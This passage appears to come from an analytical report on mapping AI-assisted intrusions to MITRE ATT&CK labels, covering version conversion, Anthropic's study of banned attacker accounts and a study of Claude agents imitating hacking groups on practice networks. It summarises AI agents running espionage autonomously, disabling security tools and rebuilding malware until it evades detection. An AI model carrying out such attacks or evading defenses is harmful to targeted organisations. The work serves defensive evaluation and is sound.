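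| B | T1562 | 1 | T1685, T1686 | 2 |

If only parent techniques are counted, agent A has a wider range than agent B in v18 but a narrower one in v20. At the finest level, each agent has two techniques in both versions. A difference of one technique between agents can therefore come from how MITRE groups behaviors, especially if the evaluator counts only parent techniques.

The number of tactics can change too. If an agent hid a file and disabled a security tool, those actions fall under one of the 14 tactics in v18, but two of the 15 in v20.

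### Why language models use retired identifiers

MITRE created the entry for T1685 on April 14, 2026, so a language model trained on earlier text will probably use the old identifier, T1562.001, when an agent disables a security tool. A later training cutoff may not solve the problem, because many years of reports, detection rules and training material contain the old identifier.

In Xuan and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly labeled the unhooking function as Impair Defenses (T1562). The correct label would now be T1685, and an exact comparison would count the old answer as both a false positive and a miss. If 6 of 100 correct labels are for disabling tools and a model uses the retired identifier for all six, its precision and recall can't exceed 94%, even if it recognizes every action.

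Lupinacci and colleagues used v19 labels in Trace2ATT&CK to test models whose training cutoffs came before that version, which may have affected the results. Some of the improvement from giving the models a list of current names and identifiers may have come from replacing retired ones, but the published averages don't separate retired identifiers from other identifier errors.

Looking up identifiers in v20 will catch T1562.001, but it won't catch T1211 used with its old, broader meaning. Comparing names can help, because a model that writes "T1211 Exploitation for Defense Evasion" is using the old definition. But checking names alone would accept "Disable or Modify Tools", which is the name of both T1562.001 and T1685, so the program should check the name and identifier together.

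A lookup also can't find a technique that the model never proposed. An older model may recognize prompt injection but not have learned that ATT&CK now has techniques for it. The prompt should therefore include the target version's names and definitions, particularly for techniques newer than the model's training data. An evaluator can test whether the model follows those definitions or reverts to the old ones by giving it a few commands whose labels changed in v19 or v20.

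### Converting old labels

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK Sync* points out that most projects use whichever ATT&CK version was current when they began, so labels routinely need to be converted between versions. For example, TRAM's labels follow v13, and Anthropic's dataset of real cases follows v18. ATT&CK Sync provides machine-readable changelogs that show cumulative differences between versions, so an evaluator doesn't have to work through each release in turn.

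MITRE publishes changes to ATT&CK in several forms. The simplest is a layer file, which colors the ATT&CK matrix by type of change. Each entry gives an identifier, a tactic and a type of change, but not the technique that replaced a revoked one. The release notes do name replacements; those for v19, for example, list Default Credentials, a technique for industrial systems, as revoked by a sub-technique of Insecure Credentials. Each major release also has a more detailed JSON changelog, which is a better starting point for a program than the layer file. For v19, MITRE added a conversion table, or crosswalk, in JSON and CSV, which D3 Security describes as listing every move, revocation and merger from the split of Defense Evasion.

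A program that uses the layer files needs to handle small irregularities. In MITRE's August file, the comment for a patch is misspelled "patche". T1546 also appears twice because it belongs to two tactics, so counting entries instead of identifiers would give seven changed techniques instead of six.

A conversion from v18 to v20 could work as follows:

1. Find the version of every label. If a dataset doesn't state it, some identifiers provide evidence. T1685 can't come from v18, and T1562 isn't valid in v20. Identifiers such as T1046 don't help, because they are the same in both.
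2. Keep labels whose techniques have not changed or have only a patch. Compare the old and new definitions of techniques with a major or minor version change, and mark any whose meaning is different.
3. Replace revoked identifiers that have a single successor. T1562.004 becomes T1686, and T1562.001 and T1562.006 both become T1685. If one action had both of those last two labels, remove the duplicate.
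4. Read the original action again if the technique was split or redefined. An action labeled T1211 stays there if the agent exploited a flaw to hide, but becomes T1687 if the agent exploited it to disable a defense.
5. Read actions with deprecated labels again, since the changelog gives no replacement. Some may fit another technique, and others may end up with none.
6. Search the old transcripts for behavior that matches newly added techniques. Keyword searches or a language model can find candidates, including actions that previously had no label.
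7. Check that every resulting identifier exists in v20, and have an expert review a sample of the automatic conversions.

Even when ATT&CK merges techniques, updating a label can require rechecking the original action. Elastic and D3 Security both recommend changing T1562 to T1685. This works if the original labeler used T1562 for general interference with defenses and had sub-techniques available for everything else. In a dataset that records only parent techniques, T1562 may also refer to a firewall change, which should become T1686. If the original commands are gone, a changelog is not enough to determine which new label is correct.

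A correct conversion can also be less specific than the new version allows. Changing T1562.004 to T1686 is correct for any system firewall, but v19 added T1686.003 for the Windows firewall. If the record includes the operating system, a program can choose the more specific label for Windows machines. Otherwise, someone has to look at the command.

Log clearing may need similar care, because the new definition of Indicator Removal (T1070) describes selective deletion that leaves other data looking normal. An old T1070.002 label usually becomes T1685.006, but if the agent deleted only the log lines about its own login, an expert might now prefer T1070.

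Updating an old dataset's labels is usually easier than converting a new dataset's labels back to the old version, because a merged technique can correspond to several old ones. For example, a T1685 label could mean T1562, T1562.001 or T1562.006 in v18.

Most of the work is still automatic. Suppose a v18 dataset has 1,000 labels, including 40 for T1562.001, five for T1211 and ten for T1562 with no sub-technique. If no other techniques changed, a program converts the 40 and keeps 945, and experts reread the remaining 15 actions. Searching the transcripts for newly added techniques takes extra time, because the relevant actions may have no old label.

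### What to record with each label

A label should include enough information for someone to convert it later. For the stopped antivirus program, a converted record might look like this:

```
attack_version: 20.1
matrix: Enterprise
technique: T1685 Disable or Modify Tools
tactic: TA0112 Defense Impairment
original_label: T1562.001
original_version: 18.1
conversion: automatic merger
labeler: expert_2
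evidence: run 17, action 42
command: systemctl stop clamav-daemon
```

The record should include both the tactic's name and its identifier, because TA0005 alone could mean Defense Evasion or Stealth. It should also keep the original label so that a mistaken conversion can be undone. If a language model assigned the label, the record should also identify the model and the version of any ATT&CK definitions in its prompt.

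Evidence matters most when a technique splits, because someone will have to judge the action again. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* gives its ATT&CK version and describes the behavior behind individual labels. Under Account Discovery (T1087), for example, it lists the attacker's use of Claude Code to search database tables for accounts with high privileges. Such a description is often enough to reconsider a label, but an agent transcript can be better evidence because it contains the exact command and output. An evaluator should keep both the command and the output, even after the first labeling is complete.

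## What has labeling shown about real and simulated AI intrusions?

Attackers who use AI mostly want help writing malware, and the number of techniques they use is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. These are the main findings of Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, which appears to be the largest published set of ATT&CK labels on AI-assisted attacks. A smaller study of agents on practice networks found that technique counts varied widely between networks, even with the same attacking model. Neither study reports an error rate for its labels, so the large differences they found are more reliable than the small ones.

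### Anthropic's 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing ones with enough detail to label. For each account, the team summarized the activity, extracted the tactics, techniques and procedures from the summary, and mapped them to ATT&CK v18. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics in that version and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. About 99% of the observations mapped to the Enterprise matrix and the rest to the Mobile matrix.

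An observation seems to be one technique used by one account, however often the account used it. Accounts averaged 16.7 observations each, and the median account used 16 different techniques. Guru and colleagues also call the observations "actions", but an account that scanned a thousand networks would probably add only one observation for scanning, the same as an account that scanned one.

| Label | Share of accounts |
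|---|---|
| T1587 Develop Capabilities | 69.0% |
| T1587.001 Develop Capabilities: Malware | 67.3% |
| T1027 Obfuscated Files or Information | 64.7% |
| T1005 Data from Local System | 55.9% |
| T1562 Impair Defenses (since retired) | 54.9% |
| Any Lateral Movement technique | 6.5% |

560 accounts used Claude to develop malware and 54 used it for lateral movement. Fewer than 12 used it for remote services such as SSH. Attacks on cloud systems and escapes from containers, which are common in other intrusions, were also relatively rare.

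The team gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Many traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so an attacker with working malware but no known victim would score zero. Adding them gives that attacker a score above zero, but it also means the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

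The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, so a wider range of techniques doesn't explain the higher scores.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) includes an analysis of 11 months of the same data, so its similar median of 15 techniques isn't independent confirmation. In *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a blog post about the full report, Munera (2026) adds that less than 1% of the 793 attackers in that analysis, or at most seven, were rated high or critical risk. Guru and colleagues found that techniques such as OS Credential Dumping (T1003) were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts. If "highest-risk" means the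 top two tiers, one or two wrong labels could change those ratios considerably.

### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. ATT&CK lists the campaign as C0062. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with attack tools, and connected the model to open-source penetration-testing programs so that Claude could run commands and choose the next step itself. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), people intervened only at a few key moments.

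GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score of 100, but it was labeled with 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's high risk to its scaffolding, the software around the model that let it link the stages of an attack without waiting for a person.

One case can't show that technique counts are generally uninformative, but the rest of the data also suggests they are. The correlation between an account's technique count and its risk score was 0.27, so the count explains about 7% of the variation in scores. Attackers' skill also made little difference to the count, which averaged about 16 for the least skilled and about 20 for the most skilled.

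Labeling errors could have weakened the correlation, because random noise in a measurement hides part of its relationship with anything else. Suppose only half of the variation in technique counts reflects real differences between accounts. Without the noise, the correlation would be

0.27 / √0.5 ≈ 0.38,

which is still modest. An error in the other direction is also possible. If investigators wrote longer summaries for the accounts that worried them most, those accounts would have more labels because of the extra detail, and the true correlation would be below 0.27. Either way, the conclusion that technique counts are a weak measure of risk seems sound.

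The finding that lateral movement was the best marker of high risk is less secure. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But Guru and colleagues say their scoring gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights. If the label raises an account's score, some of the difference comes from the scoring method. They checked for this circularity when they studied technical skill, by removing skill from the score before measuring its correlation with the remaining components, but they don't report a similar check for individual techniques.

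### What the labels describe

Each label required two steps of interpretation, first from the account's activity to a summary and then from the summary to a technique, so the work is closer to labeling threat reports than to labeling commands. Guru and colleagues don't say whether people or a language model did either step, and they give no error rate or measure of agreement between labelers. Anthropic's shorter article and the discussion of AI in Verizon's executive summary don't give either. Experts could estimate the labels' precision with fairly little work by checking about 550 of them, the sample size calculated earlier for agent transcripts.

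The labels also mix requests for help with attacks that took place. Guru and colleagues describe both techniques that attackers used and techniques they asked the model for. Verizon describes its median of 15 as techniques for which an attacker "researched or used" AI assistance.

Suppose someone asks Claude to write a program that steals saved passwords, switches off antivirus software and disguises its own code. A labeler could reasonably assign Malware (T1587.001), Data from Local System, Impair Defenses and Obfuscated Files or Information. These four labels, the most common in the study, would all come from one program that may never have run on a victim's computer. On the four-level evidence scale, malware development is achieved once the program works, but impairing defenses is only planned until someone runs the program against a target.

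Readers have interpreted one of these labels, T1005, in opposite ways. Guru and colleagues say its frequent use shows attackers harvesting data from compromised systems. *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* (Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues, 2026), an article from the security company Vectra, describes the same 55.9% as attackers "pulling data from the attacker's own systems". ATT&CK supports the first reading, because it places T1005 under Collection, which covers gathering data from a victim. But Cardiet and colleagues may be right that much of the AI-assisted work took place on the attackers' machines, where they wrote the code that would later gather the data. The published label doesn't show where the activity took place, which matters to defenders because their network alarms can only catch activity on their own networks.

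Anthropic selected accounts with detailed records, which probably have more identifiable techniques than the average banned account, so the median of 16 may be too high for attackers in general. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude, so the 6.5% figure for lateral movement is the share of accounts that used Claude for it. An attacker who used Claude to write malware and then moved through a network by hand wouldn't be counted.

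Ten times as many accounts are labeled with malware development as with lateral movement, which is still too large a gap for ordinary labeling errors to explain. The count of 54 accounts is less reliable on its own, because wrongly labeling 3% of the other accounts would add more than 20 to it. The changes over the year are smaller still, with Account Discovery (T1087) rising by 8.9%, Automated Exfiltration (T1020) rising by 6.2%, and Phishing (T1566) falling by 8.6%. It isn't clear whether these are relative changes or percentage points. Anthropic interprets them as a shift toward work inside victims' networks, which is plausible, but a change in how investigators wrote their summaries could produce differences of this size.

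### Behavior without an identifier

All 13,873 observations fit an ATT&CK category, but this isn't evidence that the categories are sufficient. The team built the dataset by looking for ATT&CK techniques in the summaries, so a behavior with no matching technique would either get the nearest label or be left out.

Guru and colleagues say that the ATT&CK catalog has no identifiers for the behaviors that distinguish the most dangerous attackers. Their examples include a model that runs a whole attack, decides in real time where to go next, and carries out commands without human intervention. The prompt injection techniques in v20 cover attacks on AI systems, not these behaviors.

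The labels don't record how quickly an attacker works, as a later case shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected its malware. When a product had, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection, then prepared it for live operations. A labeler could assign T1027 for the disguised code and T1587.001 for the new malware. A programmer who did the same work by hand over several weeks would get the same two labels, although the agents' speed makes the operation harder to stop.

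Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing ones. A separate field for autonomy may be simpler, since technique labels don't depend on whether a person or a model acts. For each action, an evaluator could record whether a person ordered it, approved it or had no part in it. Agent transcripts often contain this information, but a summary of an account may not.

But autonomy may not distinguish the most dangerous attackers for long. Anthropic reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and that free agent frameworks now provide much of the same scaffolding. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

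Verizon's analysis has a related limitation. For each technique used by the AI-assisted malware it studied, Verizon counted how many known malware programs already used that technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon takes this as a sign that attackers mostly use AI for well-established methods. That may be true, but ATT&CK contains only techniques seen in earlier attacks, so a new method labeled with its closest match would also look well established. A labeler that favored familiar techniques would add to the effect.

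### Agents that imitate known hacking groups

On practice networks, researchers can record everything an agent does, which can give them much better evidence for the labels. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can imitate particular hacking groups. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a term for skilled, well-resourced attackers who often work for a government. Analysts try to identify such groups partly by their usual techniques.

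The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to act as one of five groups. The researchers based each set of instructions on the group's ATT&CK page. The agents attacked two networks, one modeled on a technology company and the other on two organizations in a military exercise. Before each attack, an AI defender, either Opus 4.6 or a much smaller model called alias2-mini, had 30 minutes to secure the network. With five groups, two networks and two defenders, there were 20 runs.

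The attackers succeeded in all ten runs on the company network. On the military network, which had stronger barriers between its parts, all ten runs ended in a successful defense or a stalemate. The researchers' table lists 16 to 41 techniques per run on the company network and 3 to 24 on the military one. The same model attacked both networks, so low counts on the military network are mainly due to the agent not getting far enough to use more techniques.

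Technique counts didn't closely follow success on the company network either. This table shows the number of techniques in each run and the number of machines the attacker fully controlled.

| Group imitated | Techniques (Opus defending) | Machines (Opus defending) | Techniques (alias2-mini defending) | Machines (alias2-mini defending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 18 | 6 | 41 | 12 |
| APT29 | 31 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
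| APT41 | 24 | 4 | 33 | 11 |
| APT44 | 30 | 2 | 25 | 10 |
| Lazarus Group | 29 | 8 | 29 | 10 |

Against the weaker defender, the APT29 agent took over twice as many machines with about half as many techniques, and the APT44 agent took over five times as many machines with five fewer techniques. An agent that quickly finds a working administrator password has less need to try other methods. Across the ten runs, the correlation between techniques used and machines taken over is about 0.4, but ten runs are too few to rule out chance.

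### How the range study assigned its labels

After each run, Balassone and colleagues gave the raw logs to "the same LLM", presumably Opus 4.6, and told it to produce a timeline with ATT&CK techniques "where applicable". A human supervisor then checked the report against the logs and corrected wrong labels. This is stronger than labeling summaries, because the supervisor could look up the command behind each label. But the researchers don't report how many labels the supervisor changed, and this kind of review can overlook techniques the model missed.

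If the labeler was Opus 4.6, it was also labeling its own work. The attacker's instructions described the techniques its assigned group was known for, with example commands. If technique names from those instructions appeared unmasked in the logs, the labeler could have copied them.

The labels include failed attempts, so a label does not show that an agent can carry out the technique successfully. On the military network, the APT28 agent made more than 50,000 password guesses without finding a valid one, and its three labeled techniques still include Brute Force (T1110). The APT29 agent has a phishing label for emails that received no response.

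Some labels are also inconsistent. Balassone and colleagues say that Active Scanning (T1595), Network Service Discovery (T1046) and Brute Force appeared in every run. Yet the table lists all eight techniques found for the APT29 agent on the military network with alias2-mini defending, and T1595 isn't among them. The agent may well have scanned the network as the others did. T1595 covers scanning a target before a break-in and T1046 covers finding services on a network, so the labeler may have given the scan one label instead of two.

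The study's most consistent finding was also labeled inconsistently. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attackers took over Velociraptor, a program the defenders used to manage their computers, and sent their own commands through it. This was labeled T1219, which covers remote access tools, in a Lazarus Group run and Software Deployment Tools (T1072) in an APT41 run. Both labels are defensible, but anyone comparing the runs by label alone would see two different behaviors.

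This affects the study's main percentage. Balassone and colleagues report a "precision" of 55% to 80%, meaning the share of an agent's techniques that also appear in ATT&CK's profile of the group it was imitating. On the company network, for example, 33 of the APT29 agents' 41 techniques were in that group's profile. The figure doesn't measure how many labels were correct. The researchers mark T1072, a technique in APT44's profile, as never observed for that group, although they also say that attackers took over Velociraptor in every company-network run with alias2-mini defending, including APT44's. Labeling that takeover T1072 would have raised the group's 60% match by only a point or two, but other choices of this kind could add up.

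The profiles also mix ATT&CK versions. The APT29 and APT41 profiles list disabling security tools as T1562.001, and the researchers mark it as observed. The APT44 profile lists it under the newer identifier, T1685, and the researchers mark it as not observed. If the labeler used the old identifier for an APT44 run, an exact comparison would have missed the match.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that AI agents undermine attempts to identify attackers by their techniques, partly because a false match with a known group is now easy to produce. The percentages alone are weak support for this because many groups share common techniques, such as password guessing. An agent imitating APT28 might also match APT29's profile fairly well. Comparing each agent with all five profiles, and adding an agent with no group to imitate, would show how much of the match came from the imitation. The evidence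 that agents start their attacks in similar ways is stronger, but all of them used the same model, software and starting instructions. The researchers acknowledge that other models might behave differently.

### How the two labeling procedures compare

| | Guru and colleagues | Balassone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material labeled | Summaries of 832 accounts | Raw logs of 20 runs |
| Who assigned the labels | Not stated | A language model |
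| Check on the labels | None described | A human supervisor compared them with the logs |
| Requests and failed attempts | Not separated from successful use | Failed attempts included |
| ATT&CK version | 18 | Not stated; old and new identifiers both appear |
| Published error rate or agreement | None in the report | None |

Because of these differences, the counts from the two studies can't be compared. The APT28 agent was labeled with 41 techniques after less than six hours on a practice network, while GTG-1002 was labeled with 30 for a campaign against real governments. The agent's labels came from a complete log that recorded every minor command, but GTG-1002's came from a summary, whose writer had no reason to mention each time the group listed a folder or looked up an account. To compare the two attackers, someone would have to label both from the same kind of record and with the same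 rules.

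## How do labeling errors distort counts of the techniques an agent used?

Labeling errors usually make technique counts too high, and the excess grows with the length of the transcript. The count includes a technique if the labeler identifies it even once, so it rarely omits one that the agent uses often. But a single false label also adds a technique. A labeler whose labels are 82% correct can therefore report 91 techniques for an agent that used 20.

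### The chance of a false or missing technique

Suppose an agent never used a particular technique, and the labeler has a probability f of wrongly assigning it to any one action. If errors are independent, the labeler avoids this mistake on all n actions with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that the technique wrongly enters the count is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 0.001, this is 1% after 10 actions, 10% after 100 and 39% after 500.

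Now take a technique that the agent used k times, and let r be the labeler's recall, its probability of recognizing each use. The technique is missing from the count only if the labeler misses every use, which has probability

(1 − r)^k.

With a recall of 0.8, the labeler misses 20% of techniques that the agent used once, 4% of those it used twice and 0.03% of those it used five times.

To get the expected count, add up the chances for all techniques. If A techniques were possible but unused, and the agent used technique i on kᵢ occasions, then

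expected count = Σ [1 − (1 − r)^kᵢ] + A × [1 − (1 − f)^n].

The first term can't exceed the number of techniques the agent used, while the second keeps growing with n until the list includes every possible technique.

Published accuracy scores often give little information about f. For example, the hit rates that Lupinacci and colleagues report don't measure how often a model assigns a particular technique when that technique is absent.

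### How 20 techniques become 91

Suppose an agent on a practice network could use 200 techniques and uses 20 of them equally often, one per action. The labeler has a recall of 0.8, and f is 0.001 for each of the 180 unused techniques. The labeler assigns an average of 0.8 correct labels and 180 × 0.001 = 0.18 false ones per action, so its precision is 0.8 / 0.98, or about 82%. CTI2TTP with GPT-4o had the same precision on threat reports.

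| Actions | Real techniques found | False techniques added | Reported count | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.0 | 3.6 | 19.6 | 82% |
| 100 | 20.0 | 17.1 | 37.1 | 54% |
| 500 | 20.0 | 70.9 | 90.9 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 113.8 | 133.8 | 15% |

The precision of the individual labels is 82% in every row. As labels accumulate, the correct ones repeat the same 20 techniques, while the false ones keep adding new techniques. In 500 actions, the labeler assigns about 400 correct labels covering 20 techniques and about 90 false labels covering 71 techniques.

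To add only one false technique in 500 actions, this labeler would need an f of about 0.000011. Its precision would then be 99.75%.

In the 20-action run, the reported count is almost exactly right only because the four missed techniques and the 3.6 false ones nearly cancel out. Errors also offset each other in real data. Haque and colleagues pooled the techniques found in many reports on each attack. For SolarWinds, their best method added 15 false techniques and missed 10 real ones, so the total was only five too high even though 25 techniques were wrong. The method added 26 and missed 15 for XZ Utils, and added 24 and missed six for Log4j.

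### When the same errors repeat

In the example, false labels are spread evenly over all 180 unused techniques. If the labeler instead confuses the agent's actions with only nine of them, so that f is 0.02 for each of the nine and zero for the rest, it still assigns 0.18 false labels per action and still has a precision of 82%. But the roughly 90 false labels in the 500-action run can add at most nine techniques, so the count can't exceed 29.

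Transcript length also matters much less in this case. The expected count is about 28 after 100 actions and 29 after 500, because nearly all the confused techniques are already on the list after the first 100. Two labelers with identical precision and recall can thus report 29 and 91 techniques for the same run. To judge how far to trust a count, an evaluator has to know how many different techniques the false labels fall on.

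Repeated commands have a similar effect, because a labeler that misreads a command will probably misread every copy of it. The number of different commands can then be a better value for n than the number of actions. If the 500-action run consisted of 100 different commands, each issued five times, and the labeler gave every copy of a command the same labels, it would add about 17 false techniques instead of 71.

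Haque and colleagues found strong signs that labelers share errors. All 15 of the BERT-like classifiers they tested wrongly assigned Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) and Phishing (T1566). All eight configurations of their large language model wrongly assigned T1190 and Deobfuscate/Decode Files or Information (T1140). Agreement between labelers is therefore weak evidence that a technique belongs on the list. Still, their best method produced 15 to 26 false techniques per attack, too many for a few confusions to explain. A labeler for agent transcripts would probably fall between the extremes of 29 and 91.

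A labeler can also miss the same techniques every time. An average recall of 0.8 could mean that it always recognizes 16 of the agent's 20 techniques and never the other four, perhaps because they are newer than its training data. The formula (1 − r)^k doesn't apply to such a labeler, which will find only 16 techniques even in a long run. If it also adds nine false ones, it reports 25.

### Comparing agents

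Suppose agent A uses 25 techniques in 100 actions, and agent B uses 20 techniques in 500 actions. With the same evenly spread errors as in the first example, the labeler reports about 42 techniques for A and 91 for B. This reverses their ranking, and B may look more versatile only because it took more actions.

Stuck agents can produce long transcripts that contain little new activity. Balassone and colleagues report that their attackers on the military network ran out of workable attack paths and fell into repetitive scanning loops well before the session ended. Those runs averaged six techniques when Opus 4.6 was defending and 15 when the smaller model was, although the attackers took over machines in only one of the ten runs. The table of technique counts doesn't give the number of actions in each run, so readers can't tell whether the attackers tried more techniques against the smaller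 model or just produced longer transcripts, with more for the labeler and its human checker to misread.

Pooling several runs has the same effect as lengthening one. The two Lazarus Group runs on the company network had 29 techniques each, but 38 between them. An agent tested twice will tend to look broader than an agent tested once. Some of the nine extra techniques are probably real, since an agent doesn't do the same thing each time. Inconsistent labels, such as the two for the Velociraptor takeovers, can also raise a pooled count even when the agent did nothing new.

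Longer records produce higher counts even when every label is correct. In *Refining manual annotation effort of acoustic data to estimate bird species richness*, human annotators working from sound recordings found between 11 and 50 bird species in the same study area, depending on how much they listened to and when it was recorded. Automatic classifiers add false positives, which *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026) warns will inflate species counts unless someone filters and verifies the detections. That study compares its sites at equal recording effort. *AutoPI* (2026) similarly compares how many prompt injection techniques different attack programs use across an equal number of successful attacks.

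An agent's style can affect the count even when transcripts contain the same number of actions. Suppose agents C and D both use the same 20 techniques in 100 actions, but D explains its plans at length, and the labeler sometimes mistakes a plan for an action. If this doubles f to 0.002, the labeler reports about 37 techniques for C and 53 for D. Writing large scripts tends to lower the count. An agent that does so takes fewer actions, which leaves fewer chances for false labels, and it may use each technique only once, in which case the labeler misses about a fifth of them.

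### Trends over time

A trend in technique counts can come entirely from changes in the test. If evaluators gave last year's agents 100 actions and give this year's agents 500, the reported count rises from 37 to 91 even if both generations use the same 20 techniques. A better labeler can also create a false decline. Halving f to 0.0005 lowers the count for a 500-action run from 91 to about 60, so an evaluator who upgrades the labeler between tests could conclude that agents had become less versatile.

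If length, style and labeler stay the same, much of the error cancels when comparing counts. Suppose new agents use 25 techniques instead of 20. In runs of 100 actions, the reported count rises by 4.5, close to the true increase of five. In runs of 500 actions, it rises by only 3.0, because the labeler would already have reported two of the five new techniques by mistake. Long transcripts can therefore inflate the count and also hide part of a real increase.

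### Claims about rare techniques

False labels most distort claims about techniques that agents rarely use. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 runs of 100 actions each, and in ten of them the agent uses one action to escape from a container, an isolated environment for running software. With a recall of 0.8, the labeler finds eight of the escapes. With an f of 0.001, it also reports an escape in about 94 of the other 990 runs. The evaluator would conclude that agents escape in about 10% of runs, when the true figure is 1%, and 92% of the reported escapes would be false.

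Even if f were ten times lower, the labeler would report about ten false escapes along with the eight real ones, so more than half would still be wrong. This makes a first sighting especially doubtful. If the only evidence that an AI agent has used a technique for the first time is one label in thousands of actions, a labeling error may well be the more likely explanation.

Missed labels weaken claims that an agent did not use a technique. If the agent used the technique once in a run, the labeler has a 20% chance of missing it. If the labeler can't recognize the technique at all, the absence of that label from 1,000 runs is no evidence that the agent didn't use it.

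### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The number of false techniques varies by chance from run to run. For runs of 100 actions in the first example, the reported count typically varies by about four techniques either side of 37. Averaging over 100 runs reduces this variation to about 0.4, but the average stays at 37, so adding runs doesn't correct the error.

Labeling errors distort the frequency of each technique less than the count of distinct techniques. Each of the 20 techniques the agent used accounts for 5% of its actions and about 4.1% of the labels, whether the run has 100 actions or 500. In the 500-action run, each of these techniques has about 20 correct labels, while an unused technique has half a false label on average. This difference is obvious in a table of frequencies but is lost in a count of distinct techniques, because a technique with one label adds as much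 to the count as a technique with 20.

Errors also don't average out when they affect one group more than another, as with agents C and D. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They used 18 models to repeat 37 social science labeling tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right on economics than another's. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. The risk approached 70% for results near the threshold of statistical significance and fell as the true differences grew.

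The models are now a year or more old and the texts were not transcripts, so the 31% may not apply to ATT&CK labels. The study does show that a model can label individual texts accurately and still produce wrong comparisons. It also found that, for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, a researcher could get a false "significant" result just by choosing among the tested models and a few rewordings of the prompt. An evaluator who tries several labelers and publishes the most interesting result could probably find a difference between almost any two agents.

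### Is coverage still useful as a rough summary?

Inflated counts are unreliable even as a rough measure of technique coverage, because the excess varies between runs. In the first example, it is 17 techniques for one run and 71 for another. The excess depends on the run's length, which has little to do with an agent's range of techniques.

Some conclusions hold despite labeling errors. If one agent uses 50 techniques and another uses 20, each in 100 actions, the labeler reports about 62 and 37. The agents are still in the right order, but the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.7. A claim that an agent used a common technique is also reliable when many labels on different commands support it, unless the labeler systematically confuses that technique with another.

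Guru and colleagues found, from 13,873 observations, that attackers used AI for all 14 tactics. Labeling errors are unlikely to overturn this finding. Even lateral movement, with just 0.7% of the observations, has about 97 of them, and an implausible number would have to be wrong for the tactic to disappear. The total of 482 techniques and sub-techniques is much less certain. If 2% of the observations were wrong, there would be 277 false labels. In the worst case, each would be the only evidence for a different identifier, and 277 of the 482 would be false. In the best case, all of them would fall on identifiers that other accounts had used, and the total would still be right.

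Labeling errors distort the median of 16 techniques per account less than the total number of distinct techniques, because a 2% error rate produces only about one wrong label for every three accounts. The total is more sensitive because it pools all 832 accounts, and a false label in any of them can add a technique identifier.

A defender who uses the list to choose defensive measures needs the right techniques as well as roughly the right number. In Haque and colleagues' test, the best method missed only about 10% of the techniques, but that was enough to cause the 23% gap in defensive measures. False techniques add unnecessary measures and don't replace the missing ones, so the errors can't cancel out as they do in a count.

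## How can technique counts be corrected for labeling error?

The best way to correct a list of techniques is to read the actions behind each entry and drop the entries they don't support. This removes false techniques but can't find missing ones, so experts also need to label a random sample of actions. A formula can correct the labeler's figure for the share of runs that use a technique, but it works well only for fairly common techniques, and only with error rates measured on the same kind of runs.

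### Checking every technique on the list

A labeler should cite the actions that support each technique. A reviewer reads the cited actions and the steps around them until one clearly shows the technique. If none does, the reviewer removes the technique from the list.

Checking the labels this way takes much less work than relabeling the transcript. In the earlier 500-action example, about 90 false labels raised the count from 20 techniques to 91. The reviewer can confirm each of the 20 real techniques with one reading, but has to read all of the roughly 90 false labels to rule out the false techniques. Correcting the count to 20 therefore takes about 110 readings.

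In the 20-action run from the same example, checking removes the 3.6 false techniques but makes the count less accurate, lowering it from 19.6 to 16 when the true number is 20. A checked count is therefore a minimum, and evaluators should report this one as "at least 16 techniques".

Checking is also practical for large datasets. Anthropic's study of banned accounts reports 482 techniques and sub-techniques from 13,873 observations. If all 482 are real, one correct observation of each, or about 3.5% of the data, would confirm the total.

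Reviewers make mistakes too, partly because a proposed label is easy to accept. If a reviewer accepts one false label in 20, four or five false techniques stay on the list in the 500-action run. An evaluator can measure this error rate by mixing in actions with deliberately wrong labels and counting how many of those labels the reviewer accepts.

### Estimating what the labeler missed

Experts look for omissions by labeling a random sample of actions without seeing the labeler's output. The sample should include actions that already have labels, because a wrong label can hide a missed technique, for example when the labeler mistakes an upload for a download.

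Suppose experts label 300 actions and find no technique that is missing from the checked list. If a share q of all actions showed a missing technique, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − q)^300. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

At most about 1% of the actions show a missing technique. For other sample sizes, 3/n is a good approximation.

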